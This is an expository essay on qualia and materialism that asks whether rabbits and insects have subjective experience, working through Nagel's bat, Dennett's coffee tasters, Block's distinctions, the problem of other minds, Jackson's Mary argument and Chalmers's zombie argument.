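# Qualia, materialism, and whether animals such as rabbits and insects have subjective experience

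## What are qualia, and what does materialism say about them?

Rabbits and bees both pull back when they touch something hot. In both animals, nerve cells respond to the heat and set off the movement, and a biologist could in principle describe that sequence cell by cell. Most people believe that the heat also hurts the rabbit, but far fewer are sure that it hurts the bee. The bee may feel pain too, or it may pull away without feeling anything, much as a thermostat reacts to a warm room.

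Qualia (singular "quale") are the felt qualities of experience, such as the hurt of a pain, the look of red or the taste of coffee. To ask whether a rabbit or a bee has subjective experience is to ask whether it has qualia. Many philosophers hold that no physical description captures qualia. If they are right, materialism, the view that everything is physical or that the physical facts fix it, is false or at least incomplete. Other philosophers disagree, and some of the disagreement comes from people using the word "qualia" for different things.

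### The word and its two senses

"Quale" comes from the Latin for "of what kind". The word already existed in English when Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, brought it into philosophy in 1866. According to Keeley's history of the term, "quale-consciousness" meant a difference in quality rather than intensity. A loud note and a soft one differ in intensity, while a note and a smell differ in quality. Psychologists and philosophers then used the word in various ways for decades.

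The modern usage of "qualia" goes back to the American philosopher C. I. Lewis in 1929. Lewis worked with the theory of sense-data, on which a person who looks at an apple perceives it through a private, picture-like image in the mind. Qualia were the qualities of that image, and Lewis thought that nobody could be wrong about their own. The theory later lost favour, and some philosophers gave up qualia along with it, but others kept the word. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, by the second half of the twentieth century philosophers were using it to mean what an experience is like, without committing to any account of perception.

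The phrase "what it is like" became common through Nagel (1974), who held in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* that a creature is conscious exactly when there is "something that it is like to be that organism". Nagel explains in a footnote that "what it is like" means "how it is for the subject himself", not what the experience resembles. So to say there is something it is like to be a rabbit on a hot surface is to say that the burn feels some way to the rabbit, whereas a stone feels nothing as it warms up. This is the thin sense of "qualia", which implies no view about whether the felt quality is physical or who can know of it.

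Other definitions assume more. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, gave examples that almost anyone would accept, such as the hurtfulness of pains, the itchiness of itches and the experience of smelling a rose. But he defined qualia as features of sensation and perception "which no amount of purely physical information includes". Anyone who accepts that qualia exist in this sense must also accept that physical information leaves something out. A reader can accept the examples without accepting the definition. Jackson argued for his claim with a story about a colour scientist, but in *Postscript on Qualia* he later called the intuition behind the story mistaken.

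*Quining Qualia* (Dennett, 1988) lists four additional properties that qualia, in the loaded sense of the word, are traditionally thought to have. They are supposedly ineffable, meaning that no words could convey one to a person who had never had it. They are intrinsic, meaning that they belong to the experience itself, apart from its causes and effects. Mass is intrinsic to an object, for example, while weight depends on gravity. They are private, so no outside test could compare yours with mine. And the person who has them apprehends them directly, without working anything out.

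### Dennett's coffee tasters

Dennett chose the verb "to quine" with some irony. It comes from a joke dictionary of philosophers' names and means to resolutely deny the existence of something real or significant. He accepted that conscious experience is real and that experiences have properties, but he claimed that none of these properties is special in the ways qualia are traditionally supposed to be.

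One of Dennett's cases concerns two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who are employed to keep the flavour of Maxwell House constant. After six years, neither likes the coffee any more. Chase thinks it tastes the same to him as ever, but that he has become a more demanding drinker. Sanborn thinks his standards are the same, but that a fault in his taste buds or another part of his perceptual system has changed how the coffee tastes to him. On the traditional view, a taster's quale and his reaction to it can change separately, so Chase is reporting a change in his reaction and Sanborn a change in his quale.

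Either man could be wrong. Chase's quale may have changed too slowly for him to notice, and Sanborn may be misremembering those first cups, as an adult who returns to a childhood classroom may find the desks smaller than he remembers. Tests would help in extreme cases. If Chase cannot re-identify a coffee in blind tastings a few minutes apart, his confidence about six years seems unwarranted, and a physiologist might find a fault early in Sanborn's taste pathways. But what a taster does or reports depends on both the quale and his reaction to it, so a behavioural test cannot separate them if each has changed a little. Physiology does not settle the question either, because the physiologist still has to decide where the quale occurs on the pathway from tongue to judgement.

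Chase can do no better by introspection, because his private judgement about the coffee is itself a reaction to it. So if qualia are separate from our reactions, he cannot tell directly whether his own have changed and has to guess.

Alternatively, Chase could accept his wife's view that adding the dislike changes the experience. He could then be certain that the taste has changed, because his dislike is part of it. But the quale would then depend on its relations to his preferences and judgements, so it would no longer be intrinsic. Dennett thinks that the everyday notion of "the way it tastes" conflates these two ideas and has no secure foundation.

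This seriously damages the loaded sense but does less damage to the thin one. Chase may not know whether the coffee tastes as it did six years ago, but he can still insist that he knows how it tastes to him now. Dennett replies that nothing follows from this knowledge, since it doesn't show whether Chase is in Sanborn's predicament. But if Chase knows how the coffee tastes to him, it follows that it tastes some way to him, and the question about the bee is whether anything tastes any way to it at all. Dennett distrusts even the modest definitions, because he suspects that words like "phenomenal" bring the four special features back in. Illusionists have since directed that suspicion at the thin sense itself. The coffee story, however, assumes that the coffee tastes some way to both men.

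### Feeling, access and reflex

The word "conscious" is even more ambiguous than "qualia". Sometimes it only means awake, or able to perceive and respond to one's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* notes that it is relatively uncontroversial that a great many kinds of animals are conscious in those ways. The dispute over bees is about phenomenal consciousness, or experience in Nagel's sense, which bees have if there is something it is like to be a bee.

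In *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, Block (1994) distinguished phenomenal consciousness from what he called access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block considered speech the least important of these because he wanted to allow for access consciousness in animals without language, such as chimpanzees. He offered no non-circular definition of phenomenal consciousness and thought that one can only point to examples.

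Suppose you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's reading, you were experiencing the noise all along, but it became available to your reasoning only at noon, so until then you had experience without access. His example of access without experience starts from blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet reliably guess whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal. Real patients lack both kinds of consciousness of the line, since they can do little with the information until somebody asks them to guess. Block therefore imagined a "super-blindsight" patient who learns to prompt himself. The knowledge that there is an X in front of him pops into his thoughts, with no visual experience of an X.

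Nobody seems to have found such a patient, and the drill example relies on introspection, so a sceptic may doubt that the noise was felt before noon. The cases show that the concepts differ, but not that experience and access are two separate things in the brain. In *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, Block (1996) allowed that they may turn out to be one thing, as water and H2O did. One can also be evidence of the other even though the concepts differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares fever and influenza: each can occur without the other, but a fever is still a sign of flu. If bees turn out to use information flexibly, that may be evidence that they feel something.

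Self-consciousness is different from having experiences such as pain. In one well-known experiment, researchers painted a spot on the forehead of an anaesthetised animal and later showed it a mirror. Chimpanzees between seven and fifteen years old usually try to wipe the spot off. Monkeys do not, and human babies do nothing similar until the second half of their second year. It would be absurd to infer that a one-year-old feels no pain, and Block thinks it would be just as absurd to infer this about monkeys and dogs.

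In the hot surface example, the most important distinction is between pain and nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. Nociception can occur without felt pain. In 1874 the biologist T. H. Huxley reported that frogs went on making very similar reflex movements after he had cut the spinal cord or removed large parts of the brain. If, as he plausibly assumed, a frog without a brain feels nothing, then a body can pull away from harm without feeling anything. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that even in mammals with intact brains, including people, a "defensive survival circuit" distinct from whatever produces conscious experience controls much of what we call the fear response. So the rabbit's jerk of the paw is no better proof of pain than the bee's, and any greater confidence that the rabbit feels pain needs another basis.

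A creature is sentient if it has experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. In principle, an animal could be phenomenally conscious without being sentient if it had only neutral experiences, such as seeing light and colour.

### Materialism, functionalism and dualism

Suppose that the rabbit does feel the heat and the bee does not. Philosophers disagree about what kind of fact that would be.

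Materialists, also called physicalists, hold that whether an animal has subjective experience is a physical fact or is determined by the physical facts. Jackson, writing as an opponent, stated their thesis as the claim that all correct information is physical information. The simplest form of materialism says that each kind of experience is a kind of brain process. The stock example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, just as heat is the motion of molecules. On this version, if a rabbit felt pain and a bee did not, the rabbit's nervous system would contain a process of the right physical kind that the bee's lacked.

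Functionalism is the form of materialism that defines a mental state by its causal role, not by what it is made of. Pain, for example, might be the state that results from bodily injury, produces the belief that something is wrong and the desire for relief, and leads to groaning and moving away. A creature with a very different chemistry from ours could therefore be in pain if one of its internal states had that role. On this view, if two animals both pull away from an injury but only one is in pain, the difference lies in what their internal states do, since pulling away is only one part of the role.

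Dualists hold that experience is something beyond the physical. Descartes thought the mind was a different kind of thing from the body. Many later dualists claim only that some properties of experience are not physical. On either view, a complete physical account of the rabbit and the bee would leave out the fact that one of them feels the heat. Huxley concluded from experiments on frogs that consciousness has no effect on behaviour. This view is called epiphenomenalism, the form of dualism in which the brain causes experience but experience has no physical effects.

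*The origins of qualia* (Crane, 2000) describes the modern debate as a dilemma. Mental states seem to cause bodily movements, which suggests that they are physical, but consciousness seems to show that not everything mental is physical. Epiphenomenalists avoid the dilemma by denying that conscious experiences cause movement. On their view, the pain of a burn never causes an animal to move its paw.

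### The hard problem and two questions about animals

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) called the problem of explaining experience the "hard problem". He distinguished it from the "easy problems", which include explaining how a system discriminates and reacts to stimuli, integrates information, focuses attention, reports its own states and controls its behaviour, and how waking differs from sleep. He expected the details of these to take a century or two to work out. He called them easy because each concerns how a function is performed, so finding the mechanism that performs it completes the explanation. Explaining how a rabbit gets its paw off a hot surface, for example, is an easy problem in this sense.

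The hard problem is why performing any of these functions comes with experience. Chalmers contrasts this with genetics. Someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". It is not an obvious misunderstanding to accept a full account of how the brain discriminates and reports a colour and still ask why the person experiences it. Chalmers applied this test to Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that neural oscillations at 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness. The oscillations might explain how the brain binds an object's colour and shape together, but not why bound information should feel like anything. Koch himself had suggested in an interview leaving subjective feelings aside for the time being and studying visual awareness.

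Chalmers concluded that explaining experience requires a new kind of theory. A materialist may think the question is a good one and expect a physical answer, or may hold that no question remains once science has explained all the functions.

The hard problem is why there is experience anywhere. Which animals have it is a separate question, since people are generally sure that their friends have experiences without any idea why brains produce them. Researchers on animal minds distinguish the distribution question of which animals have experiences at all from the phenomenological question of what those experiences are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this distinction to the 2000 version of its own entry. Nagel took the distribution question as settled for his purposes. He chose bats over wasps or flounders because people "gradually shed their faith" in experience further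 down the evolutionary tree, and he wanted readers who already agreed that there was something it is like to be the animal, so that he could ask whether a human could ever conceive of what that is like.

As with bats, few people doubt that a burn feels like something to a rabbit, but it is uncertain what it feels like. For bees, the distribution question of whether they have experiences at all is still in dispute. The phenomenological question of what those experiences are like arises only if they do.

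## Why can an animal's experience not be observed from outside?

Nobody who studies a bat can observe its experience, however closely they watch the animal or measure its brain. Nagel tried to explain why, and what this might mean for materialism. He thought it no more doubtful that bats have experience than that mice, pigeons or whales do, but he expected less agreement about wasps. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020 include 1,092 philosophers' answers to a question about which groups have conscious members. Of these philosophers, 89% accepted or leaned towards cats, 65% towards fish, 35% towards flies and 24% towards worms.

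### Imagining life as a bat

Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar. They emit rapid, high-pitched shrieks, and their brains compare each shriek with its echoes. This tells them the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things about as precisely as sight tells us. No human sense works this way, so Nagel saw no reason to think that sonar feels like anything we can experience or imagine.

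You could try to imagine being a bat, with webbing on your arms and very poor eyesight, flying around at dusk catching insects in your mouth and spending the day hanging by your feet in an attic. Nagel objected that this would show you only what it would be like for you to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for a bat to be a bat. You can only draw on your own experiences, and he thought that adding to them, subtracting from them or altering them would not produce the bat's. Even if you could gradually turn into a bat, nothing in your present make-up would let you imagine what the later stages would be like.

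Nagel thought we could reasonably say that bats feel some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust, and that their sonar is a form of three-dimensional forward perception. We do not know the specific character of each experience, but Nagel argued that this is no reason to deny that it has one. Intelligent Martians who studied us might be able to ascribe only a few general mental states to us, but they would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human, and we know this because we are human. The argument works for bats only because Nagel had already assumed that bats have experiences, so it gives no reason to think that there is anything it is like to be a wasp.

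### A point of view that many can share

By a point of view, Nagel meant a type that many individuals can share, rather than something private to one individual. He thought that one person can know and say what another's experience is like if they are similar enough for one to take up the other's point of view. Two people who have burned their hands can therefore understand each other's descriptions of a burn. This understanding becomes harder as creatures become less alike, and it can be difficult even between people. Nagel could not grasp the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth, and presumably that person could not grasp his, but neither has to doubt that the other has experiences.

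So understanding comes in degrees, and Nagel allowed in a footnote that it might reach further than he had supposed. Some blind people use a simple form of sonar, detecting nearby objects by clicking with their mouths or tapping a cane. Someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's much finer sonar is like. Nagel's claim was that even forming a conception of what it is like to be a bat requires taking up the bat's point of view, not that we cannot know what it is like. A rough grasp of that point of view therefore gives a rough conception. By the same reasoning, people should be able to understand what a burned paw feels like to a rabbit better than what sonar is like for a bat, since human skin burns too.

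### Lightning and experience

The argument about materialism starts from the way science usually progresses. People first knew lightning as a flash in the sky. A Martian scientist without eyesight could never form that concept, but could still understand the electrical discharge, because the flash is only how the discharge appears to creatures that can see. Physicists likewise found that sound is a wave in air or some other medium. In each case, scientists relied less and less on the human senses while still describing the same thing. Nagel treated objectivity as a direction in which understanding can move, without assuming an end point.

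We can set aside how lightning looks and still study the discharge. But if we set aside how things are for the bat, it is hard to say what would be left of what it is like to be a bat. A more objective description would then seem to take us further from the experience we wanted to describe. Nagel thought that physicists could explain sound as waves because they left out how it sounds to a person or a dog. A theory of the mind cannot leave that out, since that is what it has to explain.

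This is also why looking inside the head does not help. When Nagel looks at the Mona Lisa, his experience has a quality that nobody would find by examining his brain. Even if a physiologist found a tiny picture of the Mona Lisa there, he wrote, the physiologist would have no reason to identify it with the experience. An electrode in a rabbit's brain can record the activity that follows a burn, and a Martian could understand the recording as well as we can. But if Nagel is right, only a creature enough like a rabbit could understand how the burn feels.

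### What Nagel left open, and Jackson's reply

Nagel thought it would be a mistake to conclude that materialism is false. In his view, we could not yet understand materialism because we had no idea how it might be true. An early Greek philosopher told that matter is energy would likewise have heard a true statement without having the theory needed to understand it. We may also have evidence for something we do not understand. Someone who knows nothing about metamorphosis might lock a caterpillar in a sterile safe and find a butterfly there weeks later. They would have reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, without knowing how this could be so. Nagel thought we might have similar evidence that sensations are physical processes.

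He also suggested that philosophers develop an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to beings who cannot have them. For example, it might convey something of the structure of sight to a person blind from birth. In the 2024 preface, Nagel objects to readers who take the essay to put consciousness beyond scientific understanding. He thinks science has to expand. He now believes that the physical sciences describe nature incompletely, though he still hopes to avoid dualism.

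Jackson was arguing against materialism at the time, but he did not think Nagel's bat example supported his case. He took Nagel's problem to be that of working out an unfamiliar experience from familiar ones. Hume had observed that a person who knows some shades of blue can work out what another shade would look like, but bats are too unlike us for this to work. Materialism makes no special claims about how far human imagination can reach, so the limits of imagination are not evidence against it. Jackson also pointed out that no information, physical or not, would let you know another person's experience "from the inside", because you are not that person. His own argument, discussed in the next section, is about information that he thought physical accounts leave out, and it does not depend on any assumption about imagination.

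The reply succeeds against the passage about webbed arms, because a materialist can say that the bat's experience is a process in the bat's brain, and that studying the process does not put a human brain into the same state. It is weaker against the comparison with lightning. Someone who could imagine bat sonar perfectly would still have to explain how an experience tied to one point of view can be identical to a process that is not. Jackson partly acknowledged this in a footnote, where he noted that by the end of the paper Nagel was objecting to all existing theories of mind for ignoring points of view, including theories that accept non-physical qualia. On that reading, Nagel was asking for an explanation that materialists did not have, and he was asking their opponents for one too.

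### How anyone knows about other minds

The question of how anyone could know that a bat has experiences also arises for other people, and philosophers call it the problem of other minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* reports that some philosophers trace the problem to a difference in how we know things. I usually know directly that I am in pain, but I learn that you are in pain from what you do and say. Telepathy would not remove this difference because, as A. J. Ayer pointed out, if I came to have your experience, it would be mine and no longer yours. The entry also notes that we can know something without knowing it directly.

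In 1865 John Stuart Mill offered what became the traditional answer, the argument from analogy. Other people have bodies like mine and behave in ways that I know are caused by feelings in my own case, so they probably have feelings too. Critics objected that this generalises from a single case and that nobody could ever check the conclusion. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson replied that being unable to check it is not obviously relevant, and that one case is enough if it establishes a link between mental states and behaviour.

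With animals, the argument can start from human beings in general rather than from one's own case alone. But Sean Allen-Hermanson, in a survey chapter also called *Animal Consciousness*, points out that this assumes we already know that other people are conscious. The argument also requires deciding which similarities count. Descartes granted that animals have sense organs like ours and that this makes it seem likely that they have sensations like ours. But he gave more weight to their lack of speech, which he considered the only certain sign of thought. In a letter of 1638 he described a vivisection in which he opened a rabbit's chest, removed ribs and pinched the aorta. Scholars disagree about whether he thought such an animal felt nothing, though Allen-Hermanson believes he did.

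Many philosophers now prefer inference to the best explanation. Nobody sees an electron, but physicists accept electrons because they explain the observations better than the alternatives. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that we accept other minds for the same reason. The alternatives are implausible. For example, God might work other people like puppets, or I might be the only person whose behaviour is caused by mental states. Chalmers thinks this inference is as good a solution as we are likely to get. But Andrew Melnyk doubts that behaviour would be enough evidence without what each of us knows from our own case.

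The inference is strongest for people who talk. *Why is animal consciousness controversial* (Birch, 2024) gives examples of conversations that need explaining: people tell one another how they felt when a goal was scored, whether they are more tired than yesterday, and whether a painting puts them in the same mood. These conversations are easy to explain if other people have experiences much like mine. Alternatively, everyone else could be a zombie, a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience, and be knowingly faking these reports. Or other people might use the same words for inner computations that feel like nothing, without anybody ever noticing. Both alternatives require a vast difference between me and everyone else, for which I have no evidence.

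Animals that cannot speak leave us less behavior to explain, but Birch thinks speech was never the only evidence of experience. Small children laugh and cry before they can talk, and a dog chasing a ball behaves as though it is excited. Saying that the dog has only an unconscious counterpart of excitement again assumes a difference for no reason. This argument is persuasive for dogs and, by extension, for rabbits, which are mammals with brains built on the same general plan as ours. It is less persuasive for bees. They have about a million neurons, and their last common ancestor with us lived a very long time ago, so it would not be especially strange if they lacked something we have.

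Klein raises a similar worry in a review of *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*, by the philosopher Michael Tye. Tye defends a principle he takes from Newton, that we should assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. If pain causes a certain behaviour in us, we should prefer to think that it causes the same behaviour in an animal, unless we have reason to think otherwise. We infer that a man writhing on the ground and clutching his ankle is in pain, but we already have many other reasons to think that he can have experiences. Whether insects can have them is the point in dispute. Biologists have often followed the opposite principle, Morgan's canon, and avoided explaining behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. Klein rejects the canon, but doubts that Tye's rule can settle the question without some theory of which similarities are relevant.

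A few philosophers think we can know that someone is in pain without inferring it. John McDowell holds that we can perceive it in their face. Fred Dretske compares this to seeing that a metal rod is hot, which we can do without seeing the heat. Even if they are right, we would see that the person is in pain without feeling the pain ourselves. Allen-Hermanson asks what background knowledge we could rely on when we look at a fish or an insect. Our experience with human faces is little help in recognizing what an insect feels, if it feels anything.

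### What privacy does and does not block

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animal consciousness, the privacy of experience supports, at best, scepticism about what an animal's experience is like. Even if we cannot conceive of how sonar feels to a bat, we may have good reason to believe that it feels some way if that feeling helps explain what bats do. Allen-Hermanson makes the same point about electroreception, the sense some animals use to detect electric fields. People cannot imagine how it feels, but the feeling may have causes and effects that they can measure.

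A sceptic who also claims that we cannot know which animals have experience needs the extra premise that experience has no explanatory connection with any behaviour except speech. On that premise, a person's report of pain is evidence of pain, but a rabbit's reluctance to put weight on a burned paw is not. If the premise is false, we could in principle infer experience in an animal that does not speak, and we might learn something about what the experience is like. If pain has characteristic effects on behaviour and we find them in rabbits, we have reason to think that the burn feels bad to the rabbit, even if we can say little more about how it feels.

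The sceptic needs a separate argument for this premise, because we cannot infer what an experience causes from the fact that only one creature has it. Birch calls some theories "near-epiphenomenalist" because they give experience only a very small causal role, such as producing reports of experience. Full epiphenomenalism denies it even that role, though Jackson argued that behaviour could still be evidence of experience. If The Times reports that Spurs won, you can expect The Telegraph to report it too, because the same match led to both reports, even though neither paper copies the other. Behaviour and pain could likewise be joint effects of the same brain process. The sceptic therefore has to rule out common causes of experience and behaviour, as well as direct effects of experience on behaviour.

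Birch writes his essay as a dialogue with an inner sceptic, who sets a higher standard for science than for everyday life. Someone who sees footprints in the snow may infer that a person walked there, but a physicist may not propose a new particle to explain one odd track. The nineteenth-century scientist John Herschel required scientists to explain an effect by causes they have independently shown to exist and to be able to produce it. Nobody has done this for conscious states in animals. Birch replies that he went to the Musée d'Orsay in 2024 because he had enjoyed a visit the year before, and he is sure that the enjoyment influenced him, rather than a simultaneous unconscious process. The sceptic answers that first-person evidence is not admissible in science. Birch once agreed, but now thinks that a total ban wastes evidence and that the harm of ignoring animals that do feel is too great.

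Introspection probably cannot show as much as Birch needs. He can notice that he enjoyed the visit and that he went back, but not whether the enjoyment or an accompanying brain process made him go back. A materialist who holds that the enjoyment is a brain process does not have to choose between these two causes. But even if Birch's argument fails, the sceptic has given no positive reason to believe that experience affects only speech, and it would be surprising if pain affected nothing else.

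A sceptic about bees can rely on the weaker claim that bees do only what people can also do without experience, and blindsight patients show that people can do some things that way. In 2024 hundreds of scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which asserts "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in mammals and birds but only "at least a realistic possibility" of it in insects. Hakwan Lau thinks the declaration exaggerates the support even for mammals and birds.

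## How do qualia become an argument against materialism?

A materialist can agree that only the rabbit feels its burn. Materialism is a claim about what exists, and it could be true even if no creature could feel or imagine another's pain. To refute it, someone has to show that experience is something more than the physical facts. Jackson's quick argument in 1982 was that nothing physical anyone could tell you captures the smell of a rose, and that materialism is therefore false. He thought this was a perfectly good argument but admitted that it would persuade few people who did not already agree with him, so he wanted premises that materialists would find harder to deny.

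### Fred and Mary

Jackson imagined a man called Fred who sees a colour that nobody else can see. Fred sorts a batch of ripe tomatoes into two roughly equal groups. If you blindfold him, shuffle the tomatoes and remove the blindfold, he sorts them into the same two groups again. He explains that the tomatoes come in two colours, red1 and red2, which to him are as different as yellow and blue. Physiologists confirm that his eyes separate two bands of wavelengths that other people's eyes do not. Even if we learned every physical fact about Fred, including how his cones respond and what his brain does with the signal, we still wouldn't know what the extra colour looks like. If surgeons could then give other people Fred's optical system, those people would be excited to find out, which would make no sense if they had already known.

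Jackson's better-known character is Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. The version of the argument that Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, defended comes to this:

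1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about other people.
2. When she leaves, she learns a fact about other people that she did not know before.
3. So some facts about other people are not physical facts.

"Physical" here includes completed physics, chemistry and neuroscience, as well as the functional roles of brain states, so functionalists have to answer the argument too. Jackson made the argument about other people's experiences because Mary had no experience of red while she was in the room, so she was missing no fact about her own experience, and any materialist expects her to learn something once her brain changes. The difficulty for materialism is that other people's experiences of tomatoes had a feature all along that was obvious to them but unknown to Mary.

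Two recent physicalist discussions do not fully answer this point. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses Mary to illustrate the difference between modelling a process and undergoing it, and to support the view that experience requires undergoing the right physical process. Jackson could accept the difference, but it does not explain why Mary would have to undergo the process to know a fact about somebody else. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) imagines two women in separate rooms who know all the physics of red but have never seen it. If one later says that her knowledge of red has changed and the other says that hers has not, their answers produce different sound waves, so the rooms differ physically. But Jackson had already granted that Mary's brain changes when she sees red. The example does bear on what causes Mary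 to believe that she has learned something, a question that later changed Jackson's mind.

The philosopher Paul Churchland objected in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985) that the argument would also refute dualism. If a dualist gave Mary a full course on qualia over her black-and-white television, she would still learn something when she left. Jackson replied that Mary doesn't need a colour television to learn physics, whereas nobody has reason to think black-and-white lectures could teach everything about qualia. This answers the objection, but it also shows how much the argument depends on the premise that Mary can learn every physical fact from lectures, which a materialist could deny.

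### Does Mary learn a fact?

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow denied that Mary learns a new fact when she first sees red. They argued that she gains an important ability instead. She can now imagine and remember red, much as someone who has read every book about swimming learns to swim by practicing in a pool.

Jackson agreed that Mary gains abilities but doubted that she gains nothing else. He imagined that she had once heard a lecture in her room on scepticism about other minds. When she sees a tomato, she first thinks that she now knows more about other people's experiences. Then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising wildly from one case. Her ability to imagine red stays the same while she worries, so she must be worrying about something else, most obviously a fact about other people. Jackson conceded that he could not prove this.

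His reply seems to me to work against the claim that Mary gains only an ability, but it does not show that the fact she worries about is new to her. A materialist can say that Mary is wondering whether other people's brains do what hers is doing now, and that she already knew this under a scientific description. She would then know an old fact under a new concept. Jackson had considered a simple version of this. Someone may know two descriptions of the same thing without connecting them, but a good enough logician could connect them, and logic alone seems unlikely to tell Mary what red looks like. So a materialist who gives this reply needs a kind of concept that Mary could not acquire by reasoning in her room. Brian Loar and David Papineau have both proposed one.

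### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson eventually decided that the scientific case for physicalism was strong enough that the arguments from intuition must be wrong somewhere. *Postscript on Qualia* argues that seeing red leaves a memory trace, which sustains our knowledge of what red is like when we are not looking at it. A false memory trace would sustain that knowledge just as well, so Jackson thought it had always been a mistake to say that only a person who had seen red could know. On this account, Mary's change from not knowing what red is like to knowing has a purely physical explanation.

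He added a rough maxim that we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. If physical events fully explain why Mary believes what she does about red, she has no good reason to think that her belief is about anything non-physical. His older example of two newspapers reporting the same match no longer reassured him, because we can infer one report from the other only because we know how newspaper reports reach us.

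Jackson still had to explain why the intuition about Mary is so strong. He now accepted representationalism, the view that an experience is by nature a representation of how things are. On this view, seeing red gives Mary a great deal of relational and functional information at a glance. Such information usually takes work to get. To find out whether a drug slows the progress of a disease, for example, you have to bring together information from many places. Information that comes at a glance is normally about what a thing is like in itself, as when we see that something is round. So it seems to Mary that she has learned about the inner nature of her experience. Since no physical description mentions such a nature, she concludes that it must be non-physical.

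Jackson's argument depends on the assumption, which he states in a brief parenthesis, that nothing non-physical acts on the brain. A dualist who thinks that experiences do act on the brain can say that the experience caused Mary's new belief. But the argument is hard to reject for anyone who shares the assumption, because it applies to every belief about qualia. It also implies, surprisingly, that if the redness of red is deducible in principle from the physical facts, as Jackson came to hold, a clever enough Mary could work out what red looks like before she leaves her room.

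### Zombies

Other philosophers argue from what we can conceive. Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, lets P stand for all the microphysical truths about the universe and Q for some truth about experience, such as that someone is conscious. P&¬Q ("P and not Q") is then the statement that everything is physically just as it is here, but nobody is conscious. In such a world we would all be zombies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* notes that few people, if any, think zombies actually exist. The argument needs only their possibility:

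1. P&¬Q is conceivable.
2. If P&¬Q is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If P&¬Q is possible, materialism is false.
4. So materialism is false.

Materialists rarely dispute that the possibility of zombies would refute materialism. Chalmers illustrates this with an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If a physical copy of our world could lack experience, then after God fixed all the physical facts, he still had to do something more to give us experience.

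Chalmers calls a statement conceivable if a perfect reasoner could not rule it out just by thinking. In this sense it is conceivable that pigs fly, but not that a proven theorem is false, because a perfect reasoner would find the contradiction even if most of us would miss it.

Some materialists think that the idea of a zombie contains a hidden contradiction too. If "conscious" just means having internal states with a certain functional role, a zombie is as impossible as a married bachelor. Chalmers and many other philosophers reject that definition. Other materialists suspect that better science will reveal the contradiction. Chalmers answers that physics describes structure and dynamics, and probably always will. He argues that nobody could deduce experience from these unless "conscious" had the functional meaning he rejects.

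The word "zombie" may also influence people's judgements. In the experiments in *Zombie Intuitions*, people responded differently depending on whether the imagined creature was called a "zombie" or a "duplicate". The paper's explanation is that the stereotype keeps affecting judgements even when the context rules it out. This is a good reason to distrust a quick reaction to the story. But Chalmers can also make his argument with a physical duplicate of you that does have experience, as long as that experience differs from yours for a moment, perhaps by a slightly different shade in the background of what it sees.

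### Water without H2O

Many materialists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They compare the case to water. We can conceive that water is not H2O, and nobody could have discovered that it is H2O just by thinking. But since water is H2O, there could not have been water that was anything else. In the same way, zombies may be impossible even though we can conceive of them.

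Chalmers thinks that what we conceive in the water case is possible, but that we misdescribe it. We imagine a place where the lakes contain a different clear, drinkable liquid, which philosophers call XYZ, and we mistakenly call it water. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of possibility.

A statement is primarily possible if there is a possible world such that, if our world turned out to be like it, we should accept the statement. If XYZ turned out to fill our lakes, we should accept that water is not H2O, so "water is not H2O" is primarily possible. A statement is secondarily possible if things could have been as it describes, with its words still referring to what they actually refer to. "Water" actually refers to H2O, so "water is not H2O" is secondarily impossible. Chalmers claims only that whatever is ideally conceivable is primarily possible, so the water case is not a counterexample.

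Materialism, though, concerns secondary possibility, so Chalmers has to get from one to the other. For words about experience this seems easy. Something can look like water without being water, but anything that feels like pain is pain. It is harder for words like "mass". Perhaps "mass" refers to whatever property in our world makes things resist acceleration and attract one another. In another world a different property might play that role, and perhaps only worlds like that contain zombies. Experience here would then depend on the hidden nature of whatever plays the role of mass in our world. This view is called Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell. Chalmers regards it as arguably a form of physicalism, though one that many physicalists would not want. His finished argument allows for it:

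1. P&¬Q is conceivable.
2. If P&¬Q is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If it is primarily possible, then either it is secondarily possible or Russellian monism is true.
4. If it is secondarily possible, materialism is false.
5. So either materialism is false or Russellian monism is true.

### Shombies

The same method also seems to work against dualism. Keith Frankish and Richard Brown, who returned to the argument in 2025, ask us to conceive of what Brown calls a shombie. A shombie is a physical duplicate of you that has exactly your experiences, in a world that contains everything physical in ours and nothing else. This involves no obvious contradiction. But if shombies are possible, the physical facts are enough for experience, and zombies are impossible. So if conceivability guarantees possibility, a perfect reasoner could not conceive of both zombies and shombies, and the rest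 of us have no obvious way to tell which one a perfect reasoner could conceive of.

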